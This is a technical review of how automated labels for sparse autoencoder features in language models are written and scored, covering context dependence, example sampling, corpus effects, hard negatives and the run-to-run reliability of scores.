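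Nonlocality differs from abstractness. The feature for specific individuals, for example, has a concrete label but high nonlocality. Lin and colleagues tested the link between the two in two ways. Features that fire when someone inserts their trigger words into unrelated text tended to have lower nonlocality, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. Features that stayed active when a model reworded the text, and more so than when its tokens were shuffled, tended to have higher nonlocality, but the correlation across 96 features was only 0.27. The ranking of features by nonlocality also changes more with the type of text in some models than in others. The average correlation between rankings on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code was 0.72 to 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, but 0.40 to 0.61 in Llama 3 8B.

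In Gemma 2 2B, average nonlocality rises through the first half of the network and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. This fits the common view that later layers deal more with context and meaning. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet for their SAEs partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

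Paulo and colleagues found that detection and fuzzing scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. If dependence on context lowered scores, they should fall over the layers where that dependence grows. This pattern is the best evidence against a simple decline, but each layer's result is a median over about 300 labels, so a small group of badly scoring abstract features would hardly affect it. Early layers may also contain more fragments that no label fits, and having fewer of them in later layers could offset worse scores for features that depend on context.

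Anyone with access to the models could settle much of this by plotting each feature's nonlocality against its label's score. Lin and colleagues report no label scores, but both groups worked with SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Scanning a whole SAE for nonlocality takes about seven or eight hours on four high-end GPUs, and detection scores take little compute.

Better-written labels would probably not raise typical scores by much. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by people for 100 features had the same median detection score as labels written by Llama 3.1 70B. The scoring tasks are a more likely cause of low scores for abstract labels.

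### Evidence outside the excerpt

The EleutherAI pipeline gives both the explainer and the scorer short excerpts, and the explainer's are 32 tokens long. A feature influenced by only 32 tokens can have a nonlocality of at most 5 bits, because $\log_2 32 = 5$. The table's uncertainty feature has a nonlocality of 5.09 bits, so in at least some texts it depends on tokens that a 32-token excerpt would leave out. In one SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, even the average feature has a nonlocality of 5.05 bits.

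Leaving out influential tokens does not always hide the concept. A reader can recognise a doubtful tone from one sentence even if the model's feature also responds to the sentences before it. This may be one reason Paulo and colleagues found that excerpt length made little difference to the scores. But they changed the length only slightly and compared medians over some 500 features, so the medians could have stayed almost the same even if a few dozen features had gained a lot from longer excerpts.

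A short excerpt can leave out the text that shows praise is insincere. Suppose a courtier in a novel tells a friend that the king's ruling was idiotic, and two pages later tells the king that it was the wisest he has ever heard. A feature that fires on the second remark because of the first would be an insincere-praise feature. A 32-token excerpt would contain only the compliment, so an explainer would probably write "compliments". The scorer, also given only the compliment, would accept that label and might well reject "insincere praise". Short excerpts therefore lower the accurate label's score without affecting the inaccurate label's score.

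### Concepts that no single word carries

Simulation and fuzzing also require the scorer to connect a label with particular tokens, which is easy when one word expresses the concept. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the word "plus" in their examples, although its long label about logical operators, conjunctions and contrasting information sounds abstract. The simulator correctly identified "plus", and the simulation score was 0.73, far above the typical value of about 0.3.

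It is much harder when the activation is spread over a passage. Suppose a courtier says "No ruler has ever judged a case as you did", and a flattery feature activates more strongly as the sentence goes on. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | No | ruler | has | ever | judged | a | case | as | you | did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
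| Prediction on key words | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even prediction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose also that the test contains a second sentence of ten words on which the feature is inactive, and that the simulator correctly predicts zero for each word. Given the label "flattery", a simulator that concentrates its predictions on "ruler" and "judged" gets a correlation of 0 over the two sentences, while one that gives every word of the courtier's sentence the same value gets 0.67. Both simulators correctly identify the flattering sentence, which would be enough for a perfect detection score.

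Fuzzing has a similar problem, because every marked token has to fit the label. Here the marked words would be "ever judged a case as you did". A scorer that applies the label literally could reasonably judge the marking wrong, because "a" and "as" do not represent flattery. An abstract label can therefore score badly on simulation and fuzzing even when it identifies the right passages, so its detection score is usually more informative.

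Detection does not help with features that fire before the relevant words appear. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next. They found no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its detection score is 0.6. The concept is clear from what the model writes when the feature is stronger, but a scorer who sees only the input has little evidence of it.

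Changing the SAE could also remove the need to find the right token. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on averaged activations, so each feature has one value for a whole stretch of text, and the scorer judges 128 tokens as a unit. They tested these SAEs on backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another. The usual cue, "wait", is an unreliable sign of backtracking. It is absent from "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which is backtracking, and present in "Please wait by the entrance", which is not. After a language model rewrote passages to remove such cues, the best feature from one of the new SAEs still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

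Part of this gap comes from the test, because the rewriting also removed words that had strongly activated the token-level features, which put those features at a particular disadvantage. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the best detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning in the study. Still, the gap suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the features rather than the scoring. For example, the label "backtracking" should not get a high score under any scoring method if the feature responds mainly to the word "wait".

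### Judges with different standards

A scorer can also have all the relevant text and still place a concept's boundary somewhere different from where the feature does. People disagree about where politeness ends and flattery begins, and there is no reason to expect a model's learned boundary to match the scorer's exactly. As an invented example, suppose a feature labeled "flattery" fires on exactly the texts that one careful reader would call flattery. If the scorer agrees with this reader on 80% of those texts and correctly excludes 99% of random negatives, the label gets (0.80 + 0.99)/2 = 0.895, about 0.1 below perfect, even though nothing is wrong with the feature or the label. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" would lose much less in this way, since few texts leave any doubt about whether they mention the bridge.

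No study found for this report measured such disagreement for flattery. The closest evidence is about abstract words in general. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated psychological experiments with 21 language models. In one, the models listed properties or situations they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers compared how often the models' and people's answers fell into categories such as physical experience, emotion, social context and word association. The models relied more on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states less. The highest correlation between a model and people was about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97.

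The models did much better at rating words on dimensions that the researchers had already named, including emotion, morality and social content. On 751 nouns, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. The difference between the two tasks resembles the difference between explaining, which requires coming up with a concept, and scoring, which only requires applying one. If the comparison holds, language models may be better at checking a label such as "flattery" than at thinking of it, and may tend to produce labels that stay close to the words in the examples. This is only a plausible extension of the results, because judging a passage is a different task from rating a noun.

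The models were also more similar to each other than to people. If the explainer and the scorer share a bias, such as an idea of flattery that people do not hold, the explainer's evaluative labels will score too high. Differences between the scorer and the feature lower those scores, and we cannot tell which effect is larger without human judgements of the same texts.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 100 features. Both sorted nearly the same percentage of features into each level, and most of their interpretability ratings differed by less than two points on a five-point scale. The matching percentages don't show that they agreed on individual features, because two judges can each call 40 of 100 features high-level and still choose different ones. And even a one-point difference in ratings is large enough to separate a good label from a mediocre one.

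### Random negatives favour labels that name the topic

The choice of negative examples probably matters most for evaluative labels, because it can change which of two labels scores higher. Suppose a feature fires on insincere praise but not on sincere praise, and one explainer labels it "compliments" while another labels it "insincere praise".

The label "compliments" is too broad, but it matches nearly every activating excerpt, so its label sensitivity is 0.95. "Insincere praise" is correct, but the excerpts often do not show that the speaker is insincere, and the scorer identifies only 60% of them. With either label, the scorer rejects 99% of random negatives, because they rarely contain praise of any kind. If the negatives are hard ones, all sincere praise, the scorer rejects 85% of them with "insincere praise" but only 30% with "compliments". That 30% is mostly praise for things such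 as books or meals, which the scorer does not classify as compliments.

| Label | Score with random negatives | Score with sincere praise as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliments" | (0.95 + 0.99)/2 = 0.97 | (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625 |
| "Insincere praise" | (0.60 + 0.99)/2 = 0.795 | (0.60 + 0.85)/2 = 0.725 |

With random negatives, the wrong label, "compliments", gets an almost perfect score, far above that of the correct label, "insincere praise". Hard negatives lower both scores, but the correct label then scores higher. A pipeline that generates several labels and keeps the highest-scoring one would therefore choose the wrong label if it used random negatives and the correct one if it used hard negatives.

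Adding a few hard negatives to a random sample would not be enough. If a share *h* of the negatives is sincere praise and the rest are random, the scorer rejects 0.99 − 0.69*h* of them when given the label "compliments" and 0.99 − 0.14*h* when given "insincere praise". The correct label, "insincere praise", only scores higher once *h* exceeds 0.35/0.55, or about 64%, which is far more sincere praise than a random sample of web text would contain.

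The hard negatives must also be texts on which the feature is inactive. If the feature also fires on most sincere praise, those texts belong with the activating examples, and "compliments" is the better label. Running the model on sincere praise would therefore test the feature as well as the label.

Paulo and colleagues expect this weakness to grow as SAEs get larger and their features more specific. They also cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. An evaluative feature's neighbours are likely to include features for the same topic without the judgement, such as sincere praise, honest mistakes or ordinary persuasion.

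This offers another possible explanation for the flat scores across layers. If explainers label context-dependent features only by topic, and the negatives are random, those labels will score well and keep the average up. A study that compared abstract with concrete features using random negatives might then find no difference in scores even if the abstract labels were much less accurate. To detect the difference in accuracy, the study would need negatives that share the topic of the activating texts but lack the quality the label describes.

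## Why do labels drift toward the most striking examples?

A label can go wrong before anyone scores it, because the explainer reads only a few of the texts on which a feature fires. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 stretches of text, and the explainer reads only the 40 with the strongest activations, which is 0.4% of the total. Its label will describe what those 40 have in common and may not fit the other 99.6%.

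Many pipelines label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. Puri and colleagues report that OpenAI's original method for neurons used the top five texts and that a later one used 10 to 20. This is reasonable in some ways, since a feature adds most to the model's activity where it fires strongly. But the strongest texts may also come from one website, treat one subject or belong to one genre, and the explainer cannot tell these coincidences from the reason the feature fires. *SAEVerbalizer*, which labels features without using example texts, argues that labels from the usual method describe what the examples share rather than what the feature represents.

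More examples of the same kind improve labels only a little. Puri and colleagues measure a label's *clarity* by having a language model write texts from the label alone. Clarity is 1 if the feature always fires more strongly on these texts than on ordinary ones, and 0 if there is no difference. When they increased the number of examples per feature from 5 to 50, average clarity for SAE features rose from 0.56 to 0.60.

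### Three ways of choosing the examples

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of sample texts affects labels for more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. The explainer wrote labels from three kinds of sample: the most strongly activating texts, a random selection of activating texts, and a fixed number of texts from each part of the activation range. The scorer then tested each label on the usual mix of 100 activating texts, spread evenly over the range, and 100 texts that don't activate the feature. These are the median scores.

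| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the strongest activations were more concise and specific than the other labels. They were better at excluding inactive texts but missed more of the activating ones. With every kind of label, the scorer recognised fewer activating texts as activations became weaker, and the drop was steepest for labels written from the strongest activations.

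These two effects partly cancel out in a score that gives equal weight to activating and inactive texts, which helps explain why the medians are so close. The detection medians differ by 0.02, while the middle half of the features spans a range of about 0.2. The labels from the strongest examples did better on the embedding score. The choice of examples therefore changes the score only slightly for a typical feature, but it can raise or lower the score a great deal for particular features.

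A label written from the top tenth of activations fits that tenth and also excludes inactive texts well. If Paulo and colleagues had tested the labels only on the strongest activations, this label would have looked like the best of the three, and they would have missed the problem. They point out that researchers commonly write labels from the top examples and then test them on a small part of the activation range.

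Part of the drop at weaker activations may come from the features themselves. For example, a label that also covered the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak responses to other landmarks would be less clear. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test is useful here because it uses no labels and they calculate its accuracy separately for each tenth of the activation range. If people or models cannot see what a feature's weaker examples have in common, a better sample won't produce a label that fits those examples.

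### The same neuron in different corpora

The texts that score highest also depend on which corpus a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a Google language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and searched about 625,000 sentences for the ones that gave it the highest values. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels.

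The top sentences for neuron 221 in the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who had searched only one of these corpora would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

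Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and note any pattern they found. Each set contained either the sentences that activated a neuron most or random sentences, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that came from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents that pattern.

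Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. Each corpus covers only a small part of all possible sentences. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the extreme end of any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic for that reason alone. Finally, people tend to find patterns, and in a further 38% of the random sets, one of the two annotators saw a pattern. An explainer that has to return a single phrase for every feature can't answer that there is no pattern, as these annotators could.

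Some of the structure did hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more common or steadily less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

These figures do not carry over directly to SAE features, because SAE features are off for most text, while BERT's neurons have some value for every sentence. Scoring also catches many meaningless patterns, because a label must predict activity on texts that the explainer has not seen. When Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an SAE whose weights were random, the median detection score was 0.54, close to guessing. But if the new texts come from the same corpus as the examples, a label that is right only for that corpus will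 still pass.

The choice of corpus matters for SAEs. In the large SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired on the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, but only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data. Labels from the two corpora were about as good, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76, but these scores don't show whether a feature got the same label from both.

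### Labels that are too narrow

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label was too narrow when it was based on the top examples. From the strongest activations, the explainer labeled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From examples across the whole activation range, it wrote a wider label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television heroine. With the wider label, the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

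These words all contain the letters "buff". The second label does not mention this. It lists two groups of meanings, one about separation and one of colloquialisms, and scores well because the list happens to cover most of the words. When the explainer had only the strongest examples, nothing in them indicated that spelling was involved, and the concept of a buffer seemed to fully explain the feature.

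### Labels that are too broad

Sampling from the whole range can cause the opposite error, a label that is too broad. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. With random activating examples, the explainer produced a label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. That label fits nearly any English sentence, and it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

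Labels also become too broad when the explainer is given only texts on which the feature fires, because these texts don't show where the feature stops firing. Choosing different activating examples cannot fix this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies the warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues to SAEs, noting that many features have easily recognised patterns even in randomly chosen activations, and that these patterns can suggest a label that also covers many texts on which the feature doesn't fire. Like Paulo and colleagues, the paper predicts that the problem will be worse in larger SAEs. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, likewise report that labels tend to be too broad and often miss a feature's additional meanings.

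Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. Its label was simply "belt". The texts that activate the feature contain that word, so the label looks right beside them. But when a model has to write new texts from the label, it doesn't use the idiom, and its texts fail to activate the feature. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like this, whose labels were close to the concept but too imprecise for a model to reproduce it.

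*SAEExplainer* describes a similar case from programming. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence written to fit that label, about buttons in an HTML template, did not activate the feature. A sentence about the programming language Dart produced an activation of 136, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded, about 81.

Labels for larger SAEs score worse on some tests and better on others. Puri and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 for their own labels and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores rose from 0.70 to 0.74 between SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 features. The two studies used different tests as well as different models. Detection with random negatives barely lowers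 the score of a label that is too broad, whereas clarity is measured on text written from the label, and text written from a broad label will usually fail to activate a specific feature. Both results would be expected if larger SAEs have more specific features but their labels don't become specific enough to match.

People write broad labels too. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 hand-labelled features from two small language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty in choosing among about seven equally likely features.

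The overlap is probably smaller in a random sample of features, because many of the 722 concern closely related points of grammar. Features in different layers may also deserve the same label. But the labels left out things the annotators had noticed and recorded in their notes. They described some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or scientific writing, and more than half of the 70 notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "sometimes". McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test this.

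### Familiar concepts in place of odd triggers

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B that share the automatic label "references to coffee" but behave differently. The one in layer 29 fires on the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". The paper also describes a test in which the model completed a sentence about a funeral where five people lowered something. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with this feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". The spelling changed while the topic stayed the same, so the feature seems to depend on the letters.

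Coffee is probably much more common than coffins in the texts that supplied the explainer's examples. If every example mentioned coffee, "references to coffee" was a sensible guess, and a person would very likely have guessed the same. This error differs from making a label too broad or too narrow, because neither widening the label to "drinks" nor narrowing it to "espresso" would bring it closer to "coff". In the same study, a feature with a label about the word "Morocco" fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

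The trigger can also be a phrase. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines a feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. The feature fires after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. The label reflects what people in the corpus usually drink, much as the song titles reflected the corpus for neuron 221.

An explainer can also replace an odd trigger with a grammatical category, as happened when the "Hates" feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs. *SAEExplainer* attributes the label to Neuronpedia's pipeline with GPT-5 as the explainer. The label fits every example containing "Hates", which is such a verb, but "checks", "signs" and "sends" do not activate the feature. A sentence listing films such as "The Dog Hates Mondays" activated it at 12.4, about four times the highest value on record.

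*SAEExplainer*'s own label for this feature correctly includes film titles with the word "Hates", but adds that they have "provocative or humorous themes". The test sentence does not show whether this addition is right, because it contains both the word and a remark about how absurd the titles are. A label can therefore include the trigger along with an interpretation that nobody has tested separately.

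The "forever" feature, labelled as lasting or eternal states, is a less certain case. *SAEVerbalizer* cites the feature's consistent peak on that one word against the label, and the peak is good evidence that the word matters. But this evidence comes from the top of the activation range, and a feature that peaks on "forever" could still respond weakly to "eternal" or "enduring". Choosing between the two labels would require testing the feature on sentences that express permanence without using the word "forever".

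The most extreme mismatch in the study of coffee features is a feature labeled as being about climate change and its impacts. It fires on almost 97% of all tokens, so nearly all of its activity must occur in texts about other things. Its strongest examples may have been about climate change, but the topic cannot explain why the feature fires in general.

### From withheld information to "deception"

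None of these cases involves deception, but the same process could easily produce the label "deception". Suppose a feature fires whenever someone withholds information for any reason, and fires more strongly the more a text dwells on the secrecy. In the invented example below, a scorer reads ten texts from each tenth of the activation range and decides which ones match each of two labels.

| Tenth of the range | Typical text | Matches "deception" | Matches "withheld information" |
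|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | An executive hides losses from the auditors | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2nd | A husband conceals an affair | 9 | 9 |
| 3rd | A witness leaves a name out of a statement | 8 | 9 |
| 4th | A minister refuses to publish a report | 5 | 9 |
| 5th | A company guards its recipe | 3 | 9 |
| 6th | Friends plan a surprise party | 2 | 9 |
| 7th | A doctor declines to discuss a patient | 2 | 8 |
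| 8th | A reviewer does not give away the ending | 0 | 8 |
| 9th | A job advertisement omits the salary | 1 | 8 |
| Weakest | Someone ticks "prefer not to say" on a form | 0 | 7 |
| All | | 40 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

An explainer given only the top tenth has ten texts that fit both labels. Its instructions are to describe concisely what the examples share, and "deception" is shorter and describes these ten more specifically. Without the doctor or the surprise party, the explainer has no evidence that the information need not be withheld dishonestly.

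Suppose also that the scorer correctly excludes 98% of random negatives when the label is "deception" and 93% when it is "withheld information", which is vaguer and fits more ordinary texts. On the strongest tenth alone, "deception" gets a detection score of (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99, slightly above the 0.965 for "withheld information". Over the whole range, the score for "deception" falls to (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, while "withheld information" gets 0.895.

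Even a score of 0.69 would not raise suspicion, because it is only a little below the median in Paulo and colleagues' experiment and well within the middle half of their features. Someone who looked up the feature would also find that its top examples all involve deception.

The label would also depend on the corpus. In medical advice, the strongest examples might all concern doctors and patients, and the label might be "patient confidentiality". In film reviews, it might be "avoiding spoilers". Both labels would describe the same feature as "deception", but only "deception" would alarm a safety researcher who saw the feature become active while a model kept a customer's address private.

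Sampling evenly across the activation range would make an accurate label more likely. With 40 examples, four from each tenth of the range, about 16 would involve deception. The explainer might label the feature "withheld information". It might also fail to identify what a fraud, a recipe and a job advertisement have in common, and produce a label as uninformative as the one about prepositions and articles.

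### Do explainers prefer moral language?

In the invented example, the explainer can produce the label "deception" without any preference for moral words, because every text it is given supports that label. Explainers may also use morally loaded words when the examples support a neutral description equally well or better, but the studies discussed above do not measure this. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the language models used for rating and writing texts may be biased, but their example concerns how models treat different languages. A model might label an English feature with the concept alone, but add the name of the language for a feature in any other language.

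Individual cases are mixed evidence for this drift. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature that fires on the word "exposure", including in a passage about camera settings, but its label is the more dramatic "exposure to hazards or influential experiences". However, GPT-5 gave the "Hates" feature a dry grammatical label that does not mention hatred, even though the trigger is an emotionally charged verb. Researchers also picked these cases because the labels were wrong, so the cases provide little evidence of how often explainers choose loaded words. The "exposure" label could also be a result of sampling, if most of the strongest examples happened to be about noise or chemicals.

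An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the texts given to the explainer. Researchers could assemble sets of 40 texts about withheld information, vary how many involve deception, from none to all, and record how many it takes before the explainer writes "deception" instead of a neutral label. They would then repeat the test with a theme that is just as specific but morally neutral, such as secret recipes. If the label changed at 15 texts about deception but only at 30 about recipes, the explainer would be giving extra weight to the moral theme. The comparison would need many pairs of themes, because a story about fraud may also be more vivid than one about a recipe. People would also have to label the same sets to show whether the effect is specific to language models.

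## How far can one feature's score be trusted?

Someone who looks up a feature labelled "deception" usually finds only that label and at most one score from each scoring method. The label and scores come from a single run of the pipeline, with one corpus, one selection of examples, one explainer and one wording of the label. If a second run would give the feature a very different score, the first score is weak evidence about the label.

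### The same features, scored again

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one of four things at a time: the corpus (two of general text, one of Wikipedia and one of computer code), the sample of texts (five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 most activating), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment.

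They summarise the results with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the features' typical scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. If the first is 0.003 and the second is 0.001, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. When the ICC is near zero, a feature that outscores the others in one run is no more likely than they are to score well in the next.

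The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

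An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when run-to-run noise far exceeds the differences between features, so the negative values are best read as zero.

Rewording a label hardly affects its simulation or detection score, and detection scores also change little when a different model writes the label. Scores are far less stable when the texts change. Changing the corpus can legitimately change a score, because a feature may respond to different things in code and in encyclopedia articles. But that cannot explain the low values for random draws, which all come from one corpus and from the same feature's top 100 texts.

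One feature of Pythia-160M received almost the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scoring therefore needs to be repeated even when the label stays the same. A feature of Apertus-8B, by contrast, got four unrelated labels from the four corpora: titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions, and assembly code. Their detection scores were all between 0.60 and 0.65, so they give no reason to prefer any one label.

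Some of the instability in simulation affects all features at once. In Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. With about 240 features and a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, chance would move the average by only a few hundredths, so something else must have differed between the draws. The software may have picked texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. If the scorer tended to give earlier texts higher numbers, all the scores would then rise or fall together.

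The poor results for fuzzing also call for caution, because average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than guessing, compared with a median of 0.76 in Paulo and colleagues' experiment. If the scorer can hardly do the task, its scores will reflect few real differences between features, which lowers the ICC. This version of fuzzing is clearly unreliable, but a version on which labels score higher might be more reliable.

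Detection scores were bunched together too. Each used up to ten activating and ten inactive texts, so a single text can change a score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features within a draw was also about 0.05, so a typical feature differed from the average by about one text. A low ICC is to be expected with so little spread.

Larger tests reduce this noise. Suppose a label has sensitivity *p* and specificity *q*, and the test uses *n* activating and *n* inactive texts. The standard error of its detection score is

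$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The invented "don't stop" label from the discussion of detection has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so its score of 0.825 has a standard error of 0.08 with ten texts of each kind and 0.025 with a hundred. That gives a margin of about ±0.16 in the smaller test and ±0.05 in the larger one. The formula accounts only for random variation in which texts the scorer reads, and not for the possibility that other examples would have led the explainer to a different label.

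### Groups of features and single features

Average detection scores were much steadier than individual ones. Over the five draws they stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in Pythia-160M and at about 0.60 in Apertus-8B. Researchers could therefore use detection to compare a group of abstract features with a group of concrete ones. With 120 features in each group and a standard deviation of 0.055, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so a real gap of 0.02 would probably show up. Simulation is riskier because its averages moved by more than 0.6 between draws, so both groups would have to be scored on the same draw. A steady average can still be biased, because in every draw random negatives favour labels that name only the topic.

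A single feature's score is much less reliable. Suppose a "deception" feature in Pythia-160M has a detection score of 0.75, where the average is 0.62. With an ICC of 0.18, the best guess for its score in another draw is 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.13, or about 0.64. Most of its lead over the average would vanish. In Apertus-8B, where the ICC is 0.07, a lead of the same size would vanish almost entirely.

Selecting the best-scoring features has the same problem. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the top ten features by detection score overlapped between draws at or only modestly above chance. In Pythia-160M, two draws shared fewer than one top-ten feature on average. Ties probably contribute, since many features must have had identical scores. Even with the texts held fixed, the two explainers' top tens for Pythia-160M shared only about one feature, despite the ICC of 0.75.

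Averaging over several draws would make the scores more reliable, but raising the ICC for detection to 0.75 would take about 14 draws in Pythia-160M and about 40 in Apertus-8B, by the usual formula for combining repeated measurements. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a less demanding check, which is to repeat the scoring over a few draws and treat the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5.

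They tested only one layer of each model and one scorer, and they did not analyse abstract features separately. Abstract features might well be less stable. Ten texts that share a word will support much the same label in every draw, but ten texts that share only an attitude could suggest "fraud" in one draw and "secrecy" in another. This is a guess, but repeating the draws for both kinds of feature could settle it with fairly little work.

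### A rule that never reads the label

A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still have little to do with the label. Chen looked at the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. The language models acting as scorers had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, but a simple rule that uses neither the label nor the words of the text reached 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares the texts. For an activating text, it finds the token on which the feature fires most strongly and cuts out a 17-token window around it. The strongest token is therefore in the middle, in ninth place, in 91.3% of the activating texts. The software then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, so the strongest token is always marked.

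An inactive text has no activations to mark, so the software marks tokens at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so for a given feature the marks fall in the same places in every inactive text, and almost never on the ninth token. Anyone who answers "yes" when the ninth token is marked and "no" otherwise will nearly always be right, whether the label is "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge", or there is no label.

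The number of marks is a second clue to whether a text activates the feature. The software gives each inactive text as many marks as the average activating text has active tokens, rounded up, but it leaves weakly active tokens in activating texts unmarked. Inactive texts therefore average 3.6 marks and activating texts 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969.

Neuronpedia's stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the scoring software and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. An error in this reconstruction would affect where the marks fall in the inactive texts. If they fell at random places instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule's result is safer because it does not depend on where the marks fall.

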